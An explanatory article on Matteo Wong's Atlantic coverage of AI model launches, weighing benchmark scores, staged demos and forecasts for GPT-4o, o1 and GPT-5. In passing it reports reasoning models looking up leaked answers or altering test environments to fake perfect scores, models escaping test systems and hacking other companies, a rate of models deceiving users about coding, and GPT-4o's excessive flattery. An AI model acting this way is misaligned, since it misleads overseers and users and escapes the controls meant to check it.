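# Matteo Wong's coverage of major AI model launches and the gap between hype and performance

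## Matteo Wong's launch articles and the claims that companies make

Matteo Wong is a staff writer at the American magazine The Atlantic, where he reports on artificial intelligence. Since late 2024 he has written about a series of new language models (the programs that write a chatbot's answers) and the companies that make them. He also covers topics other than product launches, such as the nonprofit mission of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in *OpenAI Can Stop Pretending* (May 2025). In August 2026 he discussed AI companies' dangerous mistakes in *When AI Models Go Rogue* on WNYC, a New York public radio station.

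What a company says a new model can do when it releases it is a launch claim. It may be a test score, a demonstration or an executive's description, and on the day of release few people outside the company are in a position to check it. Wong has written about the same few companies for long enough that many of their claims have since come true or failed. His main articles on launches and on the progress of AI are these:

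- *The GPT Era Is Already Ending* (December 2024), on the full release of OpenAI's o1, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem in many steps before it answers.
- *The Rise of Fluid Intelligence* (about April 2025), on François Chollet, an AI researcher who holds that chatbots pass tests without being intelligent.
- An August 2025 article on OpenAI's GPT-5, which he praised as a product.
- *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (August 2025), on the people who warn of an AI catastrophe, whom he found more panicked and harder to dismiss.
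- *OpenAI Is in Trouble* (December 2025), on Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's lost lead.
- *Anthropic Is at War With Itself* (January 2026), on a company that warns of AI's dangers and keeps building it.
- *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?* (February 2026), on forecasts of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a loosely defined term for a system that matches people at any task that involves thinking.
- *Claude Mythos Is Everyone's Problem* (April 2026), on an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities and the power such models give to private companies.
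- *It May Be Time to Panic About AI* (August 2026), on models that broke out of their makers' test systems and hacked other companies.

### The Atlantic's agreement with OpenAI

Wong's employer, The Atlantic, does business with OpenAI, the company he writes about most. On 29 May 2024 the magazine announced a partnership that makes its articles discoverable inside ChatGPT and gives it a say in how OpenAI's future products present news, according to OpenAI's *A content and product partnership with The Atlantic* (2024). Axios reported in *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024) that the multi-year deal lets OpenAI train its models on the magazine's archive. The parties did not disclose the financial terms, according to Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Strikes Licensing Deals With The Atlantic and Vox Media* (2024). A day after the announcement, the magazine published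 *A Devil's Bargain With OpenAI* (2024), an article critical of the deal.

Wong discloses the arrangement in parentheses when he writes about OpenAI. He called it a "corporate partnership" in December 2024 and December 2025, and a "content-licensing agreement" in August 2026. The last two disclosures appear in articles that OpenAI probably disliked. This is some evidence of his independence, though readers can't see which stories a magazine decides not to run.

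### Language models and benchmarks

Developers train a language model on very large amounts of text. Wong explained in his o1 article for The Atlantic that the program works out statistical relationships between words and uses them to predict the most likely next word. According to an explainer from the University of Edinburgh, the design behind today's models goes back to work by Google researchers in 2017, and the models improved as developers trained them on more text. Developers also train the newer reasoning models by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, in which they set increasingly hard problems and reward results that score well.

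Neither kind of training specifies in advance which abilities a model will have. An AI company and its customers have to try the model to learn what it can do.

The usual measure of performance is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The makers of one example, Chollet's ARC-AGI, are frank about its limits. Each puzzle teaches the solver a small skill and then tests it. One of the people behind the test explained in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* that it measures the ability to learn within a narrow domain and therefore does not measure AGI. A benchmark score shows only how a model did on the benchmark's tasks. Any broader conclusion is an inference, which launch announcements tend to leave to the reader.

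### Four kinds of launch claim

A benchmark score is the easiest launch claim to check. Good evidence for it would be a test in which someone other than the company runs the released model on the same tasks, under stated conditions, with questions that can't have been in its training data. Before the release, only the company and the testers it invites can test the model. Afterwards, anyone with access to it can, if the tasks are available.

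Accurate benchmark scores most often mislead through selection. A company can run twenty benchmarks and publish only the twelve it won, without reporting a false number. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, the model appeared to far outperform OpenAI's best on a set of evaluations, but Wong noted that Google had shared them. He had other evidence that OpenAI was slipping: it had held no convincing lead on the major benchmarks for months, and Gemini's user base was growing several times faster than ChatGPT's. He also quoted Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, who gave up ChatGPT after two hours with Gemini 3. Benioff's view is independent of Google's scores, but it reflects only one person's brief experience.

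Unequal conditions can also distort a comparison. OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1 that the company previewed in December 2024, solved 82.8% of 400 public ARC-AGI puzzles at a cost of $6,677, as the software developer Simon Willison recorded on his weblog. A second configuration solved 91.5% with roughly 172 times the computing power. If cost rises in step with computing power, the second run cost about $1.15 million, or some $2,900 a puzzle, and solved about 35 more puzzles. Both scores are real, but someone who sees only the higher one beside a rival's result from a cheap run is comparing budgets as much as models. On a later version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored 3% in 2025 against 60% for the average person, according to a forum post titled *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. Readers can infer little about today's models from that score, but it shows how much a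 result can depend on which version of a test a company quotes.

Leaked answers can also inflate benchmark scores. Developers collect training text from the web, where benchmark questions circulate, so a model's training data may include the answers, and its score then reflects memory. Some test makers keep a set of answers private for this reason. Outsiders can seldom check the training data because companies disclose little about how they build their models, and lately they have disclosed less. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that the average score on a transparency index had fallen from 58 to 40, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index. By August 2026, Wong was describing a newer version of the problem, in which reasoning models searched online for leaked answers during a task or altered the test environment so that it always returned a perfect score.

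A staged demonstration is weaker evidence than a score. It shows that the model did something at least once, with inputs and conditions the company chose. Outsiders can't learn how often the model succeeds until they have the feature and can test it on their own material. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o's voice in May 2024 with a 15-minute live demonstration before an audience of its own employees, according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new voice welcomes interruptions* (2024). A column in The Japan Times (2024) pointed out that Google had faked a similar skill, talking about what a camera sees, in a demonstration the previous December.

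Rehearsals can hide problems even when nobody fakes anything. When Meta launched new smart glasses in September 2025, a cook on stage asked their AI assistant to guide him through a recipe, and it twice skipped the opening steps. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said afterwards that the command to start the assistant had set it off on all the glasses in the building and overloaded the server. He said this hadn't happened in rehearsal because there were fewer glasses in the room.

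*Strategic misrecognition and speculative rituals in generative AI*, a journal article, takes a harsher view of product launches in general. It places them in a tradition of public spectacle whose main effect is to keep redefining "intelligence" in favour of the newest machines and their owners. This is an interpretation, not a measurement, and it applies better to claims about "intelligence" than to claims about a voice feature that customers can try for themselves a few weeks later.

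Comparisons between AI models and human experts are often less precise than they sound. A sound comparison would say who the experts were and how many took part, give people and model the same tasks, time and tools, and have graders score the work without knowing whose it was. Outside researchers can run such a trial, but it usually takes months because they need access to the model and a group of willing professionals. OpenAI promised a "Ph.D.-level expert" in GPT-5 without waiting for outside researchers to run one.

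Test conditions and the choice of task both matter a great deal. Wong found an example of the first in OpenAI's own account of o1. The company said that the model had beaten most human contestants on a coding test, but people could submit only 50 solutions to each problem, and o1 needed 10,000 to reach that result. As for the choice of task, *The Rise of Fluid Intelligence* recalled that early claims about the intelligence of chatbots rested largely on exams such as the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and even an introductory exam for sommeliers. Such exams sample a person's knowledge on the assumption that someone who does well also has the other abilities the profession requires. That assumption may be false for a program.

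In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly all human experts. In *Anthropic's Mythos Moment Feels Familiar, and Not in a Good Way* (2026), the software developer Joseph Crawford objected to the apocalyptic framing. Anthropic had limited the model to selected organisations, so most security researchers could neither confirm nor refute the comparison with human experts. Four months later Wong wrote that top models from Anthropic and OpenAI had shown near-superhuman hacking powers.

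Tests on launch day can't confirm a forecast. The best available support is a measured trend, a forecaster with a good record, and wording specific enough that the forecast could turn out wrong. After the launch of Gemini 3, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that his company had equally good models and would release them soon. Outsiders could check this claim by waiting for the release and running the same benchmarks. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief scientist has set 2028 as the target for a fully autonomous AI researcher. That target has a date, but people could still disagree about what counts as "fully" autonomous.

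AGI has no agreed definition, which makes claims about its arrival hard to test. About two weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, the essay *AGI is Here* declared that AGI had arrived, based on what its author would have expected of AGI in 2018. That same month, in *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?*, Wong quoted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who thought AGI might be another decade away, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said it had already gone "whooshing by". These people may not disagree about any facts, and no evidence can show that any of them is wrong until they settle on a definition.

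### Three gaps that "hype" runs together

Calling a launch "hype" means saying that the product fell short of what was promised. Products can fall short in quite different ways, and different evidence is relevant to each.

Sometimes the model fails to do what the company claimed it could. Wong recalled that the first demonstration of Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, contained a factual error. The assistant in Meta's glasses could not get through a recipe. The way to find such failures is to repeat the task. One bad answer is enough to refute a claim that the model is always right, but it takes many trials to refute a claim that it is usually right.

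Sometimes a feature works but arrives late. The evidence is the gap between the date the company showed the feature and the date ordinary customers could use it. Lateness is a milder fault than failure, but outsiders can find it hard to tell them apart, since a company may hold a feature back because it does not work well enough yet. GPT-4o's voice feature raised that question in 2024.

Sometimes a model performs as measured but matters less than the company promised. Benchmarks can't settle this dispute, because it is about what the measured ability is good for. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported an early hint of such a gap in *AI #195* (November 2026). OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one outside index of capability and trailed it by only three points on another, yet the first feedback from users was unpromising. Mowshowitz warned that it was very early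 and put off his verdict until people had spent some time with the model. Waiting was sensible, because a model's usefulness takes at least weeks to show, even when its scores are ready on launch day.

A launch can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Days after the Mythos announcement, Fortune published a cybersecurity veteran's view that the real problem is fixing software flaws rather than finding them. He could be right even if everything Anthropic wrote about the model's skill was true.

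## GPT-4o and o1: a voice demonstration and a claim of reasoning

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Metz and Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI debuts a speedier model for powering ChatGPT and more free features*, described it as a faster and cheaper version of the model behind ChatGPT, from a company trying to keep its lead in a crowded market. OpenAI claimed in *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) that the model could answer speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person does in conversation. It also claimed that GPT-4o matched the earlier GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, did better in other languages, and cost developers half as much. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that it brought "GPT-4 level intelligence to everyone, including our free users", according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts new model with enhanced real-time voice abilities* (2024).

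On English text, then, OpenAI mainly claimed parity at a lower price. The real novelty was the voice.

### One model in place of three

ChatGPT could talk before GPT-4o. One model transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 read the transcript and wrote a reply, and another model turned the reply into sound. Users waited 2.8 seconds on average for an answer from GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds for one from GPT-4. The transcript also kept only the words, so GPT-4 couldn't detect whether a user sounded upset, how many people were talking or what was going on in the background. It couldn't laugh or sing because it could pass only text to the next model.

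OpenAI trained GPT-4o as a single neural network on text, images and sound together, so it can take in and produce sound without an intermediate transcript. By OpenAI's figures, this cut the delay to about one-seventeenth of GPT-4's. Because the model receives the audio itself, it can also, in principle, respond to tone of voice. Axios reported that in the launch demonstration the assistant joked, chided, pretended to blush and coped with interruptions.

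The 320-millisecond figure measures how quickly the model starts to answer, but not whether it starts at the right moment, which later proved to be a weak point.

### What customers received

On launch day, customers received a model that accepted text and images and replied in text. OpenAI promised subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month plan, an early version of the voice feature "in the coming weeks", then postponed it to make fixes. A small group of subscribers got it at the end of July 2024, eleven weeks after the demonstration, and most others got it in late September. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety document the company had promised at launch, is dated 8 August.

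Early reviewers were therefore testing a different product from the one shown on stage. One spent two weeks with it for The New York Times' *The New ChatGPT Offers a Lesson in A.I. Hype* (2024), published on 31 May and reprinted in the Bangkok Post on 5 June as *Must do better*. The reviewer called the demonstration "essentially a bait and switch" and found no meaningful improvement on GPT-4. The chatbot edited prose well and translated Mandarin and Cantonese phrases adequately, though its accents were slightly off. It solved some of the easier geometry problems from photographs but got harder ones wrong. It also gave "Wonderful", which has three syllables, when the reviewer asked for a four-syllable word beginning with W.

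Taylor Nguyen, a physics teacher in California, also tested the chatbot, with a problem about a man on a swing. It made several logical mistakes and corrected them only after feedback from Nguyen that a student could hardly have given. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, gave it a puzzle in which block C sits on block A, block B is on the table, and the task is to stack A on B on C without moving C. This is impossible because C is on top of A, but GPT-4o kept proposing solutions that moved C, as earlier versions had.

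A handful of tries by three people can't establish how often GPT-4o fails. OpenAI's main claim was that GPT-4o equals GPT-4 Turbo on English text, so the lack of meaningful improvement fits that claim better than the reviewer's tone suggests. OpenAI did say that the model reasoned better, but the evidence it gave the reviewer was a gain of about two percentage points on general-knowledge questions. The reviewer also had ChatGPT draw a *Where's Waldo?* puzzle, and it drew a giant Waldo. This didn't test GPT-4o at all, because the model could output only text at that point and a separate image program must have done the drawing.

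The review is more damaging to the demonstrations. OpenAI had published a video in which GPT-4o watched through a camera and taught geometry to the son of Sal Khan, who heads the education nonprofit Khan Academy. Customers couldn't use the camera feature, and the model they had was an unreliable tutor. "Bait and switch" is still a slight exaggeration, because OpenAI had said on launch day that voice and video would come later. But that statement was near the end of a long web page, where few people who watched the videos would have seen it.

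In his article on o1, published seven months after GPT-4o's launch, Wong called GPT-4o "another supposedly major update" that "hardly transformed the world", and mocked OpenAI for marketing a chatbot as though it were medicine or food. This is a fair reply to the company's talk of benefiting everyone, but a poor test of its specific claims about speed, price and voice, which he did not address. GPT-4o also mattered a good deal to some of its users, who demanded its return when GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025.

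Judging GPT-4o also requires specifying a version, because OpenAI kept changing the model under the same name. OpenAI advertised one update as an improvement in creative writing, but Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's latest model may be a regression in performance* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found performance had fallen to about the level of the much smaller GPT-4o-mini. The update could have improved the model's creative writing while lowering its benchmark scores.

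### The replacement of GPT-4o's voice

OpenAI began replacing this voice system, by then called Advanced Voice Mode, on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) acknowledges that Advanced Voice Mode worked in turns and relied on silence to detect when the user had finished, so a short pause for thought or some background noise could make it interrupt. The new system, GPT-Live, processes incoming sound while it is speaking and determines many times a second whether to talk, wait or interrupt. It passes harder questions to a larger model and keeps the conversation going in the meantime.

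OpenAI had been just as candid in 2024 about the three-model chain that GPT-4o replaced. Companies may be most open about a product's weaknesses when they announce its successor.

Quartz (2026) reported that free users would get a smaller version of GPT-Live by default and paying users a larger one. *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month* (McNeal, 2026) cites company figures showing that by November nearly all of ChatGPT's voice users were on GPT-Live and voice use had almost doubled since its release. OpenAI plans to retire the older voices on 11 December 2026, except for live video and screen sharing, which GPT-Live can't yet handle. GPT-4o's voice was late and had real flaws, but it was a working product that lasted about two years.

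### Why OpenAI turned from prediction to reasoning

Murati had told Axios in May 2024 that OpenAI would unveil the successor to GPT-4 later that year, but GPT-5 did not arrive until August 2025. In the meantime, OpenAI released o1, first as a preview on 12 September 2024 and then in full on 5 December. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it "the smartest model in the world". Wong's *The GPT Era Is Already Ending* appeared in The Atlantic the next day.

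Wong was suspicious of the rhetoric at first because it sounded to him like the hype on which OpenAI had built its $157 billion valuation. He also thought an average user might not notice much difference between o1 and GPT-4o. But several independent researchers he had spoken to considered o1 a notable departure from older models, and one called it "a completely different ballgame". So Wong set out to explain what had changed.

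Wong started with the theory behind the older models. Mark Chen, who led research on them at OpenAI, told him that "prediction leads to understanding," because a model has to learn something about plot and personality to guess how a story continues. Some evidence supported this. A program that OpenAI had trained to predict the text of Amazon reviews could also tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Anthropic had found a group of artificial neurons in its model Claude that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both words and pictures.

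Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, answered that a program can predict a text without understanding it. As an example, Wong noted that GPT-4 made acronyms far better from the first letters of words than from the second letters. That gap is what one would expect from a system that had mostly seen ordinary acronyms, since one that had grasped the rule would do both about equally well. Wong declined to settle the argument. He thought it "plainly asinine" of Altman to imply that the human brain is also just a word predictor, and equally ridiculous for critics to dismiss the technology as mere statistics. He argued that what mattered to OpenAI and its investors was that the products kept improving.

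By late 2024, several news organisations had reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were no longer getting reliably better models by making them bigger. The companies might be running short of good training text, and the models were already so large that further growth brought little improvement. Wong described o1 as the industry's first major attempt to overcome this problem.

### How a reasoning model works

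A conventional language model produces its answer word by word at a steady pace and doesn't go back to check it. A reasoning model first writes out its working, called a chain of thought. OpenAI explained in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that reinforcement learning taught o1 to correct its own mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and try another approach when one failed. Kambhampati compared this training to the way a chess program learns strategy by playing a million games. Chen told Wong that the aim was no longer to predict what people would write.

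This gives developers two ways to buy better answers. They can train the model for longer, or let it work for longer on each question. OpenAI's results on the AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in America, illustrate the second way:

- GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average.
- o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each problem.
- o1 solved 83% when it made 64 attempts and the most common answer counted.
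- o1 solved 93% when a scoring program ranked 1,000 attempts and picked the best.

The jump from 12% to 74% is strong evidence that the new training worked, at least for mathematics. After that, 64 times as many attempts added only nine percentage points. Wong also noted that steady improvement on a hard maths exam required exponentially growing computing power.

OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's chain of thought and gave several reasons for hiding the original, including competitive advantage. Wong called o1 the company's most secretive release yet, and the researchers he interviewed had to infer much of how it worked.

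### The critics in Wong's article

Tom McCoy, a computational linguist at Yale, had tested the preview extensively and found that it still depended on what was common in its training data. It deciphered codes more reliably when the answer was a grammatical sentence than when it was randomly jumbled words. François Chollet said that o1 could question itself to make better use of its knowledge but was "still limited to reapplying what it knows". The preview beat GPT-4o on his pattern puzzles but still did badly. Researchers at Apple found that irrelevant details could lead it to wrong answers. When they asked for the price of some bread and muffins, the preview was more likely to get it wrong if they also mentioned a plan to donate part of the order.

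Delip Rao of the University of Pennsylvania thought o1 was "categorically different" from the GPT series but probably useful for fewer things. Trial and error requires a way to tell success from failure. A computer can check a sum or run code, but there is no objective test for a beautiful poem. OpenAI's data supported this. Human raters who compared anonymous answers preferred the preview to GPT-4o by a large margin in coding, data analysis and maths, but not on some language tasks. On graduate-level science questions, o1's single-attempt score was 33 points higher than GPT-4o's in physics but less than 8 points higher in biology.

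Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, was the harshest critic. She told Wong, "It's a magic trick," and likened the method to a million monkeys typing until they produce Shakespeare.

Wong ended with an argument about money rather than a conclusion that o1 was a fraud. OpenAI had presented plans for data centres that would each need the output of about five large nuclear reactors, and it had just introduced a $200-a-month subscription for a version of o1 that used more computing power. Wong wrote that growth and debt had become proof of progress in themselves, and that this "speculative flywheel" could keep turning whether or not the models had any intelligence. Test scores can't refute that argument, because it concerns what investors will believe.

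Altman did not define "smartest" in a way that anyone could check. OpenAI was more careful, reporting that o1 had outscored experts with PhDs on the science questions but adding that this did not make it more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

### Fifty submissions and 10,000

Wong illustrated Bender's point with o1's results on a coding test. OpenAI "boasts" that o1 outscored most humans, he wrote, "but only when o1 was allowed 10,000 submissions instead" of the 50 allowed to people.

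The contest was the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), in which some of the world's best school-age programmers have ten hours to solve six problems. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra training in programming. For each problem, the system wrote many candidate programs and chose 50 to submit, using the contest's public test cases, its own tests and a scoring program. OpenAI also estimated how the system would have scored under two other conditions, one of which allowed 10,000 submissions. In *o1-ioi and o3 in competitive programming*, Tossaporn Saengja, a former IOI medallist, noted that OpenAI's next model, o3, did better on the same problems with 50 submissions than the o1 version had done with 10,000.

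| System | Submissions per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 version | 50, picked at random | 156 |
| o1 version | 50, picked by the system | 213 (49th percentile) |
| o1 version | 10,000 | 362.14 (above the gold-medal threshold) |
| o3 | 50 | 395.64 |

Under the contestants' rules, the o1 version scored 213 and finished almost exactly in the middle. It had often written a much better program but failed to identify it. With 10,000 submissions, the contest's own scoring identified the best programs, and the score rose to 362.14. This difference matters outside contests because a programmer at work seldom has a perfect grader to test 10,000 attempts. Choosing well had already added 57 points to the o1 version's score, as the first two rows show, and choosing perfectly from the larger pool would have added another 149.

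Wong's sentence is accurate by a narrow margin, since the 49th percentile is just short of "most humans", and those humans were olympiad contestants. With 10,000 submissions, the model reached gold-medal level, far better than beating most of the field. His "only" also applies just to the olympiad. In simulated contests from the website Codeforces, with a limit of ten submissions, the standard o1 ranked in the 89th percentile and the specially trained version beat 93% of competitors.

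"Boasts" is also a little unfair, because OpenAI published the middling result next to the impressive one. A member of its reasoning team, who posts on Codeforces as yummy, told programmers there that the model had "still a ways to go until top human performance".

### Which doubts about o1 survived

Later results have weakened the objection about brute force more than the others, at least for programming. The 2024 olympiad problems had been public for months when OpenAI reported o3's score, so later contests are better evidence. At the 2025 olympiad, an OpenAI system kept to the limit of 50 submissions and finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*. This time OpenAI had not trained a model specially for the event. At the 2025 ICPC, the leading contest for university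 teams, its system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025).

A limit on submissions doesn't restrict how many programs a system writes before submitting, so these results may still have taken enormous amounts of computing. But the systems had to identify their best programs, which Bender's monkeys could never do.

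Chollet's doubt is harder to judge. If "reapplying what it knows" means repeating solutions from the training data, the 2025 results are strong evidence against it, because contest organisers write new problems. The phrase could also mean combining familiar techniques in new ways, which may still be an accurate description but also fits most of what a human contestant does. In 2025, o3's low score on the second version of Chollet's puzzles suggested that reasoning models still failed on some kinds of novel problems.

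Rao's doubt held up better. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems by writing proofs in ordinary language, which three former medallists graded. It was a general-purpose reasoning model and used no code or other tools. The result extends the method beyond problems with a single answer that a computer can look up. But a proof is still either valid or invalid, and success in mathematics or programming cannot show that the same training produces better poetry or more persuasive rhetoric.

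The concern about cost also survived the move to o3, whose best score on Chollet's original puzzles depended on a very expensive run.

Wong's headline was half right. OpenAI kept the GPT name but built reasoning into the models that carried it. When GPT-Live replaced GPT-4o's voice in 2026, users could choose how long the GPT-5.5 model behind it reasoned before answering. In 2024, Wong suspected that an average user might not notice the difference reasoning made, but he later came to regard reasoning models as dangerous.

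## GPT-5: the promise of an expert and the product that arrived

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. It had saved the name for a model that would mark a new stage. An earlier candidate, known internally as Orion, had fallen short. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it made little impression, according to Platformer's *GPT-5 is alive*.

Sam Altman kept expectations high for GPT-5. The night before the launch, he posted an image of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station in *Star Wars*. He had also told reporters that the model was "something that I just don't wanna ever have to go back from" (Field, *GPT-5 failed the hype test*, 2025). He likened GPT-3 to a high-school student with "flashes of brilliance" (Smith, *ChatGPT-5 underwhelming you?*, 2025) and, at the launch event, called GPT-5 "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything"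 (Newser, *Our ChatGPT Overlords Have an Update*, 2025).

Altman was more careful about AGI. He called GPT-5 "a significant step along the path to AGI", but said it was not AGI because it doesn't keep learning once people are using it.

OpenAI had some evidence for the expert claim. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reported that on an internal benchmark of professional work in more than 40 occupations, GPT-5 did as well as experts or better in roughly half the cases. That is better than it sounds, since two equally good experts would match or beat each other only slightly more often. But OpenAI chose the tasks, outsiders couldn't check them, and an average over 40 occupations doesn't show expertise in "anything".

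### What the published scores measured

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 94.6% on AIME 2025 and 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The AIME is an American high-school mathematics exam, and o1 had drawn attention for its score on it. GPT-5 solved about 28 of the year's 30 problems, which are split evenly between two papers and have whole-number answers from 0 to 999. It worked without tools, so it couldn't run code to find an answer. The exam tests ingenuity within school mathematics, and a score of 94.6% leaves the next model almost no room to improve.

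SWE-bench Verified is closer to paid work. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects, which human developers screened to make sure they were solvable. The model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, then must change the code to pass a set of automated tests. Passing them doesn't guarantee that a maintainer would accept the change.

OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks, the ones it had validated on its own systems. If GPT-5 had failed the other 23, its score would have been about 71.5%. That worst case is unlikely, but the difference would matter when the leading models are a point or two apart. OpenAI also set its models to high reasoning effort, which it described as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience.

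### Wong's reading of the launch

Wong thought such scores had largely stopped mattering and that how a chatbot felt to use now mattered more. In *The New ChatGPT Resets the AI Race* (August 2025), he called GPT-5 "intuitive, fast, and efficient" and easy to personalise. Every major chatbot was helpful by then, he wrote, so "benchmarks, science, and rigor feel almost insignificant".

He read the launch as an attempt by OpenAI, which had about 700 million weekly users, to keep its customers. AllMind AI, a service that summarised his article for investors under the same title, explained the reasoning. OpenAI had merged a confusing list of models into one, added ways to personalise it and connected it to services such as Gmail and Google Calendar. The more of these features a customer used, the harder it would be to leave.

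Wong accepted that GPT-5 worked, but argued that AI companies were now competing on convenience and habit. Evidence that customers were leaving a pleasant chatbot for a smarter one would refute that argument.

His reading was also close to the one OpenAI was promoting. In posts during the launch, which Mowshowitz collected in *GPT-5s Are Alive: Synthesis*, Altman called the model "very smart, intuitive, and fast" and wrote that evaluations "aren't the most important thing". OpenAI had an obvious reason to take that view, since its new model was only narrowly ahead.

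### The router

The convenience that Wong praised depended on a program called the router, which broke on the first day. GPT-5 in ChatGPT was several models under one name. A fast model answered most questions and a slower reasoning model answered the hard ones. The router chose between them based on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, the tools it needed and any explicit request to "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router on users' behaviour, including which answers they preferred and when they switched models by hand.

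On 8 August Altman said that the previous day the router had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. He didn't say how questions were handled during the outage. The most likely explanation is that the fast model was answering questions that needed the slow one.

The fast model and the reasoning model differed a great deal. Dan Shipper, the chief executive of Every, had early access and found that GPT-5 sometimes made things up when he photographed a passage from a novel and asked what was going on in it. It answered accurately when he told it to think longer. One user whom Mowshowitz quoted in another post in his series rated the fast model level with GPT-4o or slightly below it, and considered the reasoning model an upgrade. People could therefore get worse answers than they were used to even if all of OpenAI's published scores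 were correct. ChatGPT also didn't make clear which model they were using.

OpenAI's simpler model line-up did not last either. By November the company was selling a model called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and Willison reminded his readers that GPT-5 was supposed to end the confusing names.

### The charts, the complaints and the return of GPT-4o

Some of the charts in OpenAI's launch presentation were wrong. One showed how often models deceived users about coding tasks. It gave GPT-5 50.0% and o3 47.4%, but o3 had the taller bar, so GPT-5 looked more honest. Platformer reported that OpenAI fixed the charts and apologised for the "chart crime". The mistake was embarrassing for a company advertising expertise, though it affected the presentation and not the model.

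Customers were angrier about losing the older models. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and two others, and most users had no warning. A Reddit thread titled "GPT5 is horrible" soon had more than 6,000 upvotes, according to RANE's *GPT-5 and the Evolution of AI* (2025). Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* described people who had lost a way of working, and Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that others had lost a model that served as a therapist, friend or romantic partner.

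Altman admitted that OpenAI had "underestimated" how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, and the company restored the model for paying subscribers within days. On 15 August, OpenAI also made GPT-5's manner warmer.

Part of what many users missed was the flattery that OpenAI had deliberately trained GPT-5 to reduce. An update to GPT-4o earlier that year had made it excessively flattering. By OpenAI's measure, the share of flattering replies to prompts designed to provoke them fell from 14.5% to under 6% with GPT-5. OpenAI warned in the launch announcement that this kind of change can make users less satisfied.

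It is hard to know how many users felt this way. Six thousand upvotes is fewer than one for every 100,000 weekly users, and satisfied users seldom post about it. Altman told journalists later that month that business demand for OpenAI's models had doubled since the release, according to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. Still, the episode was awkward for Wong's article, because he was right that people would judge GPT-5 by how it felt, but many of them thought it felt worse.

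### Tests by outsiders

Early testers liked GPT-5 but were not astonished by it. Simon Willison called it his new favourite model, one that "rarely screws up" but was no dramatic departure. Programmers disagreed about whether it was the best available. Michael Truell, who runs the coding tool Cursor, said it was the smartest model his team had seen, though he was speaking on OpenAI's livestream. The developer Mckay Wrigley thought Anthropic's Claude Code was still better and that the comparison was "not close". *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) reports that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, kept a significant lead over GPT-5 on the pattern puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

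The most informative test came from METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the model tools and has it attempt each task six times. Finally, it fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

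GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but only 27 minutes at an 80% success rate. The longer figure doesn't mean that it could work unattended for that long or do half of everything a person does in two hours. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The tasks were also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and results that a computer could mark. METR compares its human timings to those of a new hire or freelancer, because someone who already knew the project would be faster.

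### One result, several baselines

Whether GPT-5 was a large advance depends on the model it is compared with. Obsolete reported that it scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified, while GPT-4 Turbo, released less than two years earlier in late 2023, scored 2.8%. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, scored 67.6% in August 2025 with a deliberately minimal set-up, which would put GPT-5 slightly behind. OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5 was ten points higher than Obsolete's. Scores depend partly on the tools and instructions given to a model, so a gap of two or three points between different testers' results doesn't show which model is better.

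METR's figures are easier to compare because it ran the models on the same set of tasks.

| Compared with | That model's horizon | GPT-5's horizon as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5 minutes | 27 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9 minutes | 15 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 1 hour 34 minutes | 1.5 |
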